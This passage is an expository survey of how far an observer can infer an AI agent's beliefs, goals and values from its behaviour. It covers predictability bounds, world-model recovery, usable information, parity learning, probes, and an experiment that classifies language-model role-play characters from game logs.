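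The models differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1. A system will give these new patients B if it has learned Model 1 and A if it has learned Model 2. The observer can't work out which model the system has learned from more records of the old environment.

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities after the change, calculated from the agent's model. The gap in favour of B is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under Model 1 and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 under Model 2.

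Model 2 is as bad for B as any model that fits the records. B worked for everyone seen at level 1, so it must work for at least 40% of patients after the change. A failed for half of those people, or 20% of all patients, so A can work for at most 80%. The worst case for B is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The worst case for A is a model in which B works for every patient at level 1 and A works only for type 4. A's gap is then 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which is lower than its gap of −0.6 under Model 1. Without any records, either gap could be as low as −1. The records narrow the range but don't rule out either treatment.

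An observer might still bet on B, which did better among patients at level 1, and might well be right. But the bounds cover every model that fits, regardless of how likely each one is. If Models 1 and 2 were the only candidates and equally likely, the observer could predict the system's choice with at most 50% accuracy, however many patients they had seen. If Model 1 were nine times as likely as Model 2, the maximum would be 90%. The observer can't get these odds from the records and has to rely on outside knowledge about how such systems learn.

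### When the observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the terms mean the same thing. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

Suppose someone sets a variable Z to the value z, and the agent then has to decide in context c, which is the information available to it. Theorem 1 states that the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

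u·s / (s + m) > (u′·s′ + m′) / (s′ + m′).

The letters s, u and m on the left describe the cases in which the agent chose d. Of these cases, s is the share in which Z already had the value z and the context was c, and m is the share in which Z had some other value. The average utility in the cases counted by s is u. The letters with a prime are the same quantities for d*.

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that d could have after the change, and the second is the highest that d* could have. m and m′ are the shares of cases that the observer has never seen at z. The numerators count these cases as total failures for d and total successes for d*. The denominators include them because they might all end up in context c once Z changes.

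If there is no context to consider and the decision doesn't affect Z, the condition becomes

q·(a − b) > 1 − q,

where q is the share of cases already at z, and a and b are the average utilities of d and d* in those cases. The left side is the advantage that d has already shown, and the right side is the share of cases for which there is no evidence. In the hospital, B's advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than 0.6, and the difference is the −0.4 found above. If 80% of patients had been at level 1 with the same success rates, the advantage would be 0.4 and the unseen share 0.2, so the observer could rule out A. The break-even point is two thirds. Even if B always worked at level 1 and A never did, more than half the patients would have to be at level 1 already.

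A context makes this harder. Suppose 80% of patients are at level 1, half of those are tired, and the observer wants to know which treatment the system will give to tired patients. The 20% whom nobody has seen at level 1 might all be tired once they take the drug. The observer must now compare that 20% with the 40% who are tired and at level 1, instead of with the full 80%. Both fractions are two thirds, so their difference is zero and the observer can no longer rule out A.

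Statisticians had already derived bounds like these for the effects of treatments, beginning with James Robins and Charles Manski around 1990. Bellot and colleagues apply the method to an agent's beliefs about those effects. The theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so the limit applies to every possible observer. When the condition fails for both treatments, some models that fit the records favour one treatment and others favour the other, and no analysis of those records can show which are right.

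Records from a second environment can tighten the bounds. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 40% of its patients already have the planned combination. If the system is also grounded in a trial in which everyone followed the diet, and 80% of those patients were at level 1, the unseen share falls from 60% to 20%. With success rates of 100% and 50%, the worst case for B rises from −0.4 to 0.2. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment like this never makes the bounds worse. The observer can also take evidence about one decision from one environment and evidence about the alternative from another.

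### What happens under weaker assumptions

The hospital's change is unusually precise. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, it might expect the change to put each patient at the level where B fails, or at the level where B succeeds, and likewise for A. Bellot and colleagues prove that no records could then rule out any decision.

It helps somewhat to know how common each level will be. In the paper's example, the hospital moves the system to older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, and both the system and the observer know this figure. The guarantees for patients at level 1 are still weaker than when the drug fixes everyone's level. However, the bounds in the older patients' case aren't tight, so the true worst cases may be milder.

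| What the observer assumes | Worst case for B | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes everyone at level 1, and the system is exactly grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the system pursues its own notion of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system moves to a population in which 90% are at level 1 | about −0.55 | −1 |
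| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The second row relaxes grounding. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by sampling many distributions close to the recorded one and taking the lowest gap they found, a method that tends to miss the extremes. If the probabilities for each treatment can be off by up to 0.1, the exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9.

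In the third row, the system pursues its own learned notion of health instead of the recorded one. The observer knows only that at least 90% of patients recorded as doing well also did well by the system's notion. Without some link like this, the observer could learn nothing about the system's goal from the records, and both worst cases would be −1.

They also consider an agent that can't distinguish between options of nearly equal utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the alternative is better by more than some margin λ. In the example where 80% of patients were at level 1, the guaranteed gap was 0.2, which is no longer enough if λ is 0.3.

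Dropping the assumption of a competent, optimising agent makes guarantees harder to give, because it adds models the agent might have, or choices it might make under each model. The worst case over this larger set can't be better than the worst case over the original one. Knowing specifically how the agent falls short can help, however. An observer who knew that the system always repeats last year's most common treatment could predict its choices perfectly without knowing its beliefs.

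Knowledge of causes also helps. Suppose the system believes that patients who are usually at level 0 would respond to treatment at level 1 as the others do. It then expects B to work for everyone and A for half, so it will choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a milder version of this assumption, applied separately within groups of patients who share a recorded feature, still gives tighter bounds.

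Some agents don't fit the framework. The models have no feedback loops, and a system trained never to pick a harmful treatment, whatever the treatment's utility, isn't maximising expected utility.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

People thinking about fairness or harm often ask what would have happened otherwise. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell how an agent would answer such questions.

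Suppose a system decides on loans, and its decisions have an average utility of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for applicants from one group. On one account of fairness, the system regards its decisions as fair if it expects that the average would be the same had these applicants belonged to another group. Nobody observes that alternative, so the system's behaviour is consistent with any expected average from 0 to 1, which differs from the actual one by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the observed average, this range of differences has a width of 1 and includes 0. Behaviour can therefore never show that the system believes it is unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair.

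They also consider *direct discrimination*, the effect of changing an applicant's group while holding everything else about the applicant fixed. The records narrow the possible beliefs about this effect too, but the derived limits always include 0.

A decision harms someone, on the account they use, if that person would have done better under a default decision. Suppose the chosen treatment works for 70% of patients and the default for 60%. Perhaps the chosen treatment works for everyone whom the default would have helped, in which case it harms nobody. Or perhaps the default would have helped all 30% for whom the chosen treatment fails. The system's belief about the share it harms must lie between 0 and 30%. (The formula printed in the paper gives a harm of 1 when both treatments always work, where the definition gives 0, so these figures follow the definition.)

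So an observer can put an upper limit on how much harm an agent thinks it does. The lower limit is less useful because, when utility depends only on success or failure, an optimising agent picks the option that succeeds at least as often as the default, and the lower limit for that choice is always 0.

### Recovering a world model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more encouraging result than these bounds: an observer can recover a world model from an agent's choices if the agent is good at enough different goals. A world model here is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, probabilities that don't change, and an agent that can see which state it is in.

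A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a given depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Suppose a robot slips 30% of the time when it steps on a certain wet tile, and an observer wants to learn this rate. The observer gives the robot the goal of stepping on the tile ten times and either slipping at most r times or slipping more than r times. The robot has to commit to one alternative with its first move. When r is 2, the chance of at most two slips is 0.38, so the robot commits to more than two. When r is 3, the chance of at most three slips is 0.65, so it commits to at most three. From this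 switch, the observer can infer that the probability of slipping is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 steps, the robot switches when r is 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

This works like varying the price of the bookmaker's ticket, but without the complication of Ada's taxi. Both alternatives satisfy the same goal, and the agent cares only about satisfying it, so we can't mistake a difference in value for a difference in belief.

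An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close, which blurs the switch. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals about as much if its goals are ten times as deep. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error for the first agent is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know very little about rare events.

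An experiment tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem is about the true probabilities, but it also applies to beliefs. If the agent acts competently by the standard of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false. For example, a robot that thought it slipped only 10% of the time would switch when r was 1. The result shows only that such a model can be inferred from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults one when it plans.

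*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that needs only half the best success rate could toss a coin at every choice and reveal nothing.

For agents that don't randomise, he also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer might ask the robot either to slip on its next step or to avoid slipping three times in a row. The robot prefers the second, which has a probability of 0.34, compared with 0.3 for slipping on the next step. If it has to avoid slipping four times, the probability falls to 0.24 and it prefers to slip once. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of slipping is between 0.28 and 0.32.

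Cifuentes's proof also covers agents that can't fully see which state they are in, but only if the observer defines the goals in terms of the real states. An agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent sees, it can act optimally without knowing the underlying world. The proof also sets no limit on how long the agent takes, and Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if delay is penalised.

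### Why the two results are compatible

The two results differ mainly in how varied the behaviour is. The medical system has one aim and makes one decision per patient in one environment. The robot's observer can set it many goals, each with many steps, and learn a probability from the point at which the robot's choice changes. Richens and colleagues prove that multi-step goals are essential. An observer learns nothing about any single probability from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step, because such an agent can succeed by knowing which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely. Richens and colleagues compare their result to Amin and Singh's, in which an observer needs several environments to determine an agent's rewards, whereas in theirs the observer needs several goals to determine the agent's model of the environment.

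More goals wouldn't settle the medical case by themselves, though. Models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for every combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, and the procedure recovers only probabilities of this kind. Richens and colleagues make the same point about an environment where each state consists of two variables, X and Y. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. Those probabilities almost never show whether X influences Y or Y influences X, so agents that disagree about this can behave identically whatever goal they receive.

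To tell Model 1 from Model 2, the observer would need to see how the system treats patients whose blood pressure has been fixed by something else. Richens and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Alternatively, the hospital could let the system prescribe the second drug itself. A competent system would then have to know the probabilities of the drug's effect alongside each treatment, and an observer could recover them by setting the system enough goals.

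## What a limited observer can extract

The limits described so far apply to every observer, however capable. A real observer can also fail because it can't use the pattern in the behaviour that reveals the hidden state.

Suppose each agent in a population meets two strangers. Half the agents are consistent, and either help both strangers or refuse both, with equal probability. The other half are compensating, and help one stranger, picked at random, and refuse the other. Both types help each stranger half the time, so neither act alone reveals anything about an agent's type. The two acts together reveal it with certainty, because they match only if the agent is consistent. Computer scientists call this a *parity* problem, because the answer depends on whether the agent helped an even or odd number of strangers.

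One kind of observer gives each act a weight and adds up the results. It codes help as +1 and refusal as −1, calculates a score z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the agent is consistent. A consistent agent's two possible records score b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, while a compensating agent's two records score b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂. Both pairs average b, so any weights that improve the estimate for one record worsen it for another.

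Researchers usually fit such weights by minimising *log loss*, the average of −log2 of the probability that the observer gave to the true type. A confident mistake raises log loss more than an equally confident success lowers it, so the best choice here is zero for b and both weights. The observer then gives every agent a 50% chance of being consistent, however many labelled agents it learns from. An observer that multiplies the two codes gets +1 when the acts match and −1 when they don't, and is right every time. Both observers see the same acts, so the ceiling is 100% for both.

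A linear rule can be right more than 50% of the time if it only has to name a type. For example, guessing "consistent" only after two acts of help is right for three of the four equally common records. Minimising log loss doesn't produce this rule, because an observer using its weights would be most confident about the one record it gets wrong.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a particular kind of observer can get out of the data. They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of rules available to the observer. Each rule f turns a record x into a probability for every hidden state y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves:

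H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log2 f[x](y).

(Strictly, this is the lowest value that the rules can approach.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees no behaviour. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals the mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore the record, so usable information is never negative.

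In the example with two strangers, the mutual information is one bit. The usable information is one bit for the observer that compares the acts and zero for the one that adds them up. An observer that applies a cutoff to the sum, and can assign any probability to each side, gets 0.31 bits. Describing a family of observers as "linear" is therefore too vague, because the amount depends on exactly what the observer may do.

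Processing data can increase its usable information, although under the data processing inequality, it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover a plain message from the encrypted one, so both have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But the encrypted message has almost no usable information for an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it.

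Replacing the two acts with their product has the same effect on the linear observer, raising its usable information from zero to one bit and its accuracy from 50% to 100%. Adding a processing step before an observer is equivalent to giving it a larger family of rules, so better features can raise accuracy that has plateaued. They can't raise it above the ceiling, which is still 50% for the two types that both help 70% of the time.

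The observer still has to find the right feature. With 25 acts per agent, there are 300 pairs to compare and more than 33 million groups of acts whose parity might matter. A family of rules that includes all these possibilities is more likely to contain the right one, but it also contains many wrong rules that fit a small sample by chance.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between the usable information measured on N examples and its true value is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on how well the chosen family of observers can fit random noise, and the other on N and on how extreme the observers' probabilities can be. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. This makes usable information easier to estimate than mutual information, but the estimate applies only to the chosen family. An accurate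 estimate of zero for linear observers would not rule out usable information for an observer that compares acts.

### Limits on computing time

A predictive family can restrict what an observer computes once it has a rule, but it doesn't account for the time needed to find the rule. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this criticism and propose a measure that limits the two together. Applied to a data set of agents, it considers every program that can give probabilities for their hidden states within a time limit T. It then picks the program P that minimises

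|P| + the average of −log2 P(Y|X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

Time-bounded entropy is a more relevant measure here than epiplexity, because high epiplexity doesn't mean that an observer can infer the hidden state well. A very short program solves the problem of the two strangers, so the problem's epiplexity is close to zero. The best program would also be very short if a coin toss had decided each agent's type independently of its behaviour, but one bit of uncertainty per agent would remain.

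Finzi and colleagues show that the computing needed to reach the lowest possible loss can grow even when that loss is known. They used a row of 32 cells, each on or off, and updated it four times by a fixed rule that sets each cell from its own state and its two neighbours' states. They hid h cells of the starting row from a language model and trained it to predict the final row. Its loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computing required grew exponentially with h, as would be expected if the model tried all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells and discarded those that didn't fit.

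In another experiment with the same rule, Finzi and colleagues applied eight updates. A model that predicted the final row from the starting row reached the theoretical limit, but one that predicted the starting row from the final row fell short. Someone who infers beliefs from behaviour also has to work backwards, because the agent's beliefs produced its actions. But Finzi and colleagues chose a rule that researchers believe is hard to reverse, though nobody has proved that it is. Inferring the beliefs of people and AI agents from their behaviour may be much easier.

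### Why a capable model can miss the pattern

*Capacity* is the range of rules a model can represent, and *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of these rules before others. Two models with the same capacity can perform very differently when they have few examples to learn from.

Each of the four possible records of help and refusal can be assigned one of two types, which gives sixteen possible rules. Suppose three learners can represent all sixteen, and each has seen one agent, which helped both strangers and was labelled consistent. The first learner memorises this record and guesses at random for the other three, so its accuracy is 62.5%. The second prefers rules that depend on a single act, and concludes that agents who help the first stranger are consistent. It is right half the time. The third prefers rules about whether the two acts match, and is always right. After ten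 labelled agents, the memoriser is right 97% of the time on average, so the learners' preferences matter much less.

Memorising doesn't help with longer records, because 18 acts can form 262,144 different sequences. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on 18-bit examples whose labels depended on the parity of nine of the bits. There are 48,620 ways to choose nine bits from 18, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. An observer who knew the form of the rule and could check every choice would almost certainly find the right one within 25 examples.

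Paren's networks needed far more. The table shows the average results for a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

| Labelled examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 89% | 76% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 51% | 50% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The transformer's accuracy on new cases was close to chance with both 2,400 and 80,000 examples, and only its training accuracy distinguishes the two failures. With 2,400 examples, it fitted the training data, so it had too few examples to generalise. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it didn't fit the training data, which points to a failure of optimisation. The last row shows that the network had enough capacity.

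Training can fail to learn a long enough parity even with unlimited examples. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) studies networks with one layer of units between input and output, which can represent the parity of k acts with k + 1 units. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. For a long parity, almost no small change affects the error, so the steps are nearly random. Shoshani and Shamir prove that, with a standard random start and some noise in each step, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with k. Their theorem covers one simple kind of network and loss, and it doesn't show that a parity of two acts is hard to learn.

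More units can help a network find a rule that a smaller one could already represent. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) considers a parity of k acts hidden among D. When the relevant acts are known, the number of units required depends only on k. If the network must find them through noisy training steps and k is greater than 2, the number of distinct units it needs at the start also grows with D. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that larger networks can often learn parities from fewer examples.

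A larger model can also do worse when examples are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained language models of different sizes on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Under a standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did worse than one with 600 million, even after tuning. They think the likely cause is overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training data. Paren found a case where a larger transformer did worse than the original with 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps. It had one-fifteenth as many steps per example.

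### When easy clues hide the right rule

Inductive bias matters most when the data contain a weak clue that is easy to find and a strong one that is hard to find. Paren built data sets with five short parities that each agreed with the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always agreed with it. When the longer parity had ten or more bits, neither the transformer nor a simpler network learned to use it from 8,000 examples, unless the short parities had only two bits. Similarly, an observer could learn that one type of agent tends to act quickly without noticing a pattern in its choices that would identify it every time.

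Across Paren's experiments, transformers did better with noisy labels, while the simpler networks learned long parities better with plenty of data. But at the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and Paren trained them differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Noise can also make the wrong rule the best one to use. Suppose researchers want to identify agents who help all three strangers they meet. All eight possible sequences of helping and not helping are equally common, so one agent in eight is of this type, but the log records each act wrongly 25% of the time. When the log shows three acts of help, the chance that all three entries are correct is only 0.75³, or 42%. The best rule is therefore to say that no agent is of this type, which is right 87.5% of the time. If the log is later corrected, this rule will still miss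 every agent who helped all three strangers.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a similar problem in transformers. They trained them on random rules that depended on a few bits, and flipped some of the input bits in the training data. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but typically failed on clean ones. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' bias towards simple rules, because the best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler than the true one. An observer can therefore predict as well as its records allow without having learned how the hidden state produces behaviour.

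### Inverting a model or learning from examples

An observer that uses Bayesian inverse planning, like Zhu and colleagues' observer of forgetful agents, needs no labelled agents, but its designer's model of the agent limits what it can extract. If the model for the two strangers specifies that a consistent agent's acts match, the observer is right about the first agent. If the model treats the acts as independent, every record has probability 1/4 under both types, and the observer stays at 50%.

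In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to learn its own model of other agents. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises what the agent has done in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's behaviour. The network trains on many agents so that it can make good predictions about a new one after seeing very little of its behaviour.

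Rabinowitz and colleagues' simplest experiment compared the network with an ideal observer. Each agent chose between five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put) with fixed probabilities drawn at random. In one population, most agents strongly preferred a single action. An ideal observer who sees an agent from this population move left once should expect it to move left next time with a probability of about 96%. In another population, where preferences were much weaker, that probability is 25%. For each population they tested, the researchers trained a separate network on 1,000 agents, and its predictions came close to the ideal observer's.

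Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested networks on agents from populations they hadn't been trained on. The networks' errors matched those of a Bayesian observer that had started with the wrong expectations. A learned observer doesn't need a researcher to write down a model of the agent, but it depends on the agents in its training set. This simple experiment measured only predictions of actions. In a later one, the researchers also trained the network to predict agents' beliefs, which was possible because they had built agents that report where they believe objects are.

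Researchers seldom have such belief labels for people. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's beliefs without them, from data on how people behave in disasters such as wildfires. Their model represents a person's mental state as a set of yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", which can strengthen or weaken one another. A language model processes the text describing what the person has observed. A smaller model then assigns a probability to every combination of beliefs, given the previous beliefs and the new observation, and uses these probabilities to predict whether the person will wait, look for information, prepare or leave. Chen and colleagues train the smaller model to give a higher probability to the actions people actually took.

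This method has the same ambiguity as the example of the woman who might wish her neighbour well or ill. Swapping "yes" and "no" for a belief and reversing that belief's effect on action doesn't change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and use the language model's representations of the two answers to determine which is which. So the meaning of the inferred beliefs comes partly from the language model, not only from behaviour. They report better predictions of people's actions than earlier methods, but that alone couldn't show that the inferred beliefs are right, so they also compare those beliefs with what people separately reported about their own thinking.

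Human observers may have a different limit, which is how much of the evidence they use. In the undergraduate thesis *A Study on Information-Efficient Inference in Human Decision-Making*, Li (2025) asked participants to infer which of two racehorses was linked to five shapes on a screen. Li measured how much information each person's answers contained about the shapes, then calculated the most that answers containing that much information could reveal about the right horse. Most participants came close to that maximum. This suggests that many of their errors came from using little of the evidence, although Li excluded people whose answers barely depended on the shapes.

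### What a probe finds

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity contains some piece of information. When a probe succeeds, the network may have already computed the information, or the probe may have computed it from the activity.

Suppose a network watches each agent meet two strangers, and its internal activity stores both acts without comparing them. A probe that can multiply will learn to compare the acts and identify every agent's type, but the linear observer described earlier, used as a probe, will find nothing about type.

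In 2019, when researchers were using probes to look for grammar in language models, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check the results. They gave each word a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising the labels, so if it does nearly as well on them as on real grammatical labels, its success with grammar isn't good evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang argued that researchers should prefer probes that do much better on the real task.

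Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that anyone measuring how much information a network contains should use the strongest probe available, since a weaker one will underestimate it. They also pointed out that, by the data processing inequality, a network's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. In the network that stores the two acts, a strong probe would correctly find one bit of information about the agent's type, but the acts already contained that bit.

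Both arguments seem right, because they are about different quantities. Pimentel and colleagues' argument is about mutual information, while Hewitt and Liang's concern is better described as being about the information a limited probe can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. A network's activity can contain a lot of information about something in a form so complicated that a linear probe can use little of it.

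Hewitt and others later proposed measuring how much usable information the network's activity adds to a baseline, such as the network's input. A linear probe gets no information about the agent's type from the two raw acts. If the network only stores the acts, its activity adds nothing, but if one of its units indicates whether they match, the activity adds one bit. A probe that can multiply already gets the full bit from the raw acts, so the activity adds nothing in either case. Even a gain for the linear probe wouldn't show that the network uses the information. To find that out, researchers would have to change the unit's activity and see whether the network's answers change.

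## An experiment with 36 known agent profiles

Reliable labels for people's beliefs and values are lacking, so Starace and Soule assigned values to artificial agents instead. They told a language model to play one of 36 characters in a text game, then trained classifiers to identify the character from the game records. The final version of the study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

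Each character combines one of nine moral outlooks with one of four motivations. The outlooks come from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which calls them alignments. An alignment describes how good or evil a character is and how much it respects rules.

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Lawful Good | Lawful Neutral | Lawful Evil |
| Neutral | Neutral Good | True Neutral | Neutral Evil |
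| Chaotic | Chaotic Good | Chaotic Neutral | Chaotic Evil |

Starace and Soule call an agent's outlook its *belief system*, though it is closer to a value than a belief about facts. The motivation is the agent's goal in the game. A Wealth agent collects valuables, a Safety agent protects itself, a Wanderlust agent explores as much as it can, and a Speed agent tries to use few turns.

Every agent ran on Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. Its prompt defined the motivation in a few plain sentences. The prompt for wealth agents, for instance, included "If it has value, you must have it." The prompt named the alignment that made up the agent's outlook and referred the model to the second edition of the game's *Player's Handbook*, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about the alignments in training. This difference alone might make the motivations show more clearly in play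 than the outlooks.

### One turn of the game

The game takes place in a grid of 100 rooms, and the agent has to find its way from the entrance to the exit. The data came from a version in which 81% of the rooms were for encounters that test the agent's outlook and 15% were for items that test its motivation.

In one encounter, a warden offers to make the agent his deputy, with power over helpless prisoners. The agent reads a description of the room and a list of possible actions. It then asks one question about either, but it may not ask what it should do. It never gets an answer, because Starace and Soule didn't use the program they had planned for replies. The agent then rereads the description and the list, along with its question and its last few turns, and chooses an action. It also gives a short reason, which must not mention its outlook or motivation.

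Starace and Soule designed each encounter around a particular outlook, with one action that suits it, one that goes against it, and one that leaves the matter for later. They used keywords to rate every action for each of the nine outlooks. The agent can take or leave each item it finds, and the ratings for these choices depend on the agent's motivation. The table shows the ratings for two items, a golden idol that is valuable but heavy and a wheel that gives the agent five more turns.

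| Motivation | Golden Idol: take / leave | Wheel of Time: take / leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 10 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
| Safety | 1 / 9 | 2 / 8 |
| Wanderlust | 4 / 6 | 9 / 1 |
| Speed | 0 / 10 | 4 / 6 |

An agent's consistency score is the sum of its ratings over a game, divided by the highest total it could have earned. If these two items were the whole game, a Speed agent that left the idol and took the wheel would earn 14 of a possible 16 points, a score of 0.875. A Wealth agent that left both would earn 3 of 17, or 0.18. Starace and Soule kept only games that scored at least 0.7. A game can pass even if fewer than 70% of its choices were the best ones for the character, because the other choices often earn some points.

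### What the classifiers read

Starace and Soule began with 17,400 games that had passed this test. They removed games played while they were still developing the environment, and games that were incomplete or too short. This left 10,338 games with about 1.2 million recorded steps. They used 7,232 games for training, 1,547 for choosing between versions of the classifier, and 1,559 for the final test. Each game belonged to only one of these groups, so no classifier was evaluated on a game that had been partly used to train it.

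For each step, the classifiers receive six pieces of text: the descriptions of the room, the encounter and the item, the agent's action, the agent's question, and the resulting change in the game. Another model converts each text into 768 numbers. Starace and Soule add 45 numbers for things like the agent's position and how often it has taken each type of action.

The classifiers receive the agent's questions as well as its actions, but not its stated reasons. The prompt instructs the agent to base its questions on its outlook and motivation without naming either, so a classifier could use the agent's choice of words as well as what it does.

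The main classifier for motivation is a *bidirectional LSTM*, a network that reads a sequence step by step in both directions and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The best classifier for outlook is a transformer that reads only the steps with an active encounter or item, averages the results over the whole game, and predicts one outlook.

### Which characters the classifiers recognised

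Motivation was easy to infer. Every type of network that Starace and Soule tried identified it in 98 to 100% of cases. The LSTM classified every Safety and Speed agent correctly and misclassified about one in 200 of the others.

The transformer identified the right outlook in 34.0% of the test games, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. An earlier version of the paper reported about 49%. Starace and Soule trained the transformer three times from different random starting points and got 33.1%, 34.6% and 34.3%. Their reported ±0.8 points is the spread between these runs. All three runs used the same test games, so the spread doesn't include the uncertainty from which games were in the test. With 1,559 games, this uncertainty adds a standard error of about 1.2 points.

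Together, the two classifiers identified the full profile in 34.0% of games, which Starace and Soule describe as 12.2 times better than chance. Most of that improvement comes from motivation. An observer that always knew the motivation and guessed the outlook at random would do four times better than chance, and the transformer does about three times better than that.

Accuracy varied a lot between outlooks. The transformer recognised 59.4% of Chaotic Evil agents and 41.6% of Lawful Evil ones, but only 23.2% of Lawful Neutral ones. The three Evil outlooks averaged 43.0%, so the rate for Neutral Evil was about 28%. The three Good outlooks averaged 30.5%. The test contained roughly 173 games for each outlook, so each outlook's rate has a standard error of three or four points. The gap between Chaotic Evil and Lawful Neutral is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Neutral Evil and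 the average Good outlook could be.

When an agent's behaviour was ambiguous, the transformer tended to guess True Neutral. It recognised 33.9% of the True Neutral agents, but only 23% of its True Neutral guesses were right, so it guessed that outlook about one and a half times as often as it occurred. Most of the agents it mislabelled as True Neutral had Good outlooks or other neutral ones. Starace and Soule call this region of the grid the "neutral zone".

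An ideal observer might also favour True Neutral in such cases. If behaviour varies around each position in the grid, a game with no strong tendency in any direction is more likely to come from an agent in the middle than from one in any one corner. The other positions combined may still be more likely than the middle, and then the best available guess will usually be wrong.

### Why Evil agents were easier to recognise

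Starace and Soule's explanation is that many outlooks are compatible with helping and few with betrayal. A Lawful Good agent might help a stranger out of duty, a Neutral Good one out of compassion, a Lawful Neutral one because a rule requires it, and a True Neutral one to keep balance. Suppose, as an extreme case, that six of the nine outlooks always led an agent to help and the other three always led it to betray. An observer who saw an agent help would have a one in six chance of guessing its outlook correctly, compared with one in three after seeing a betrayal.

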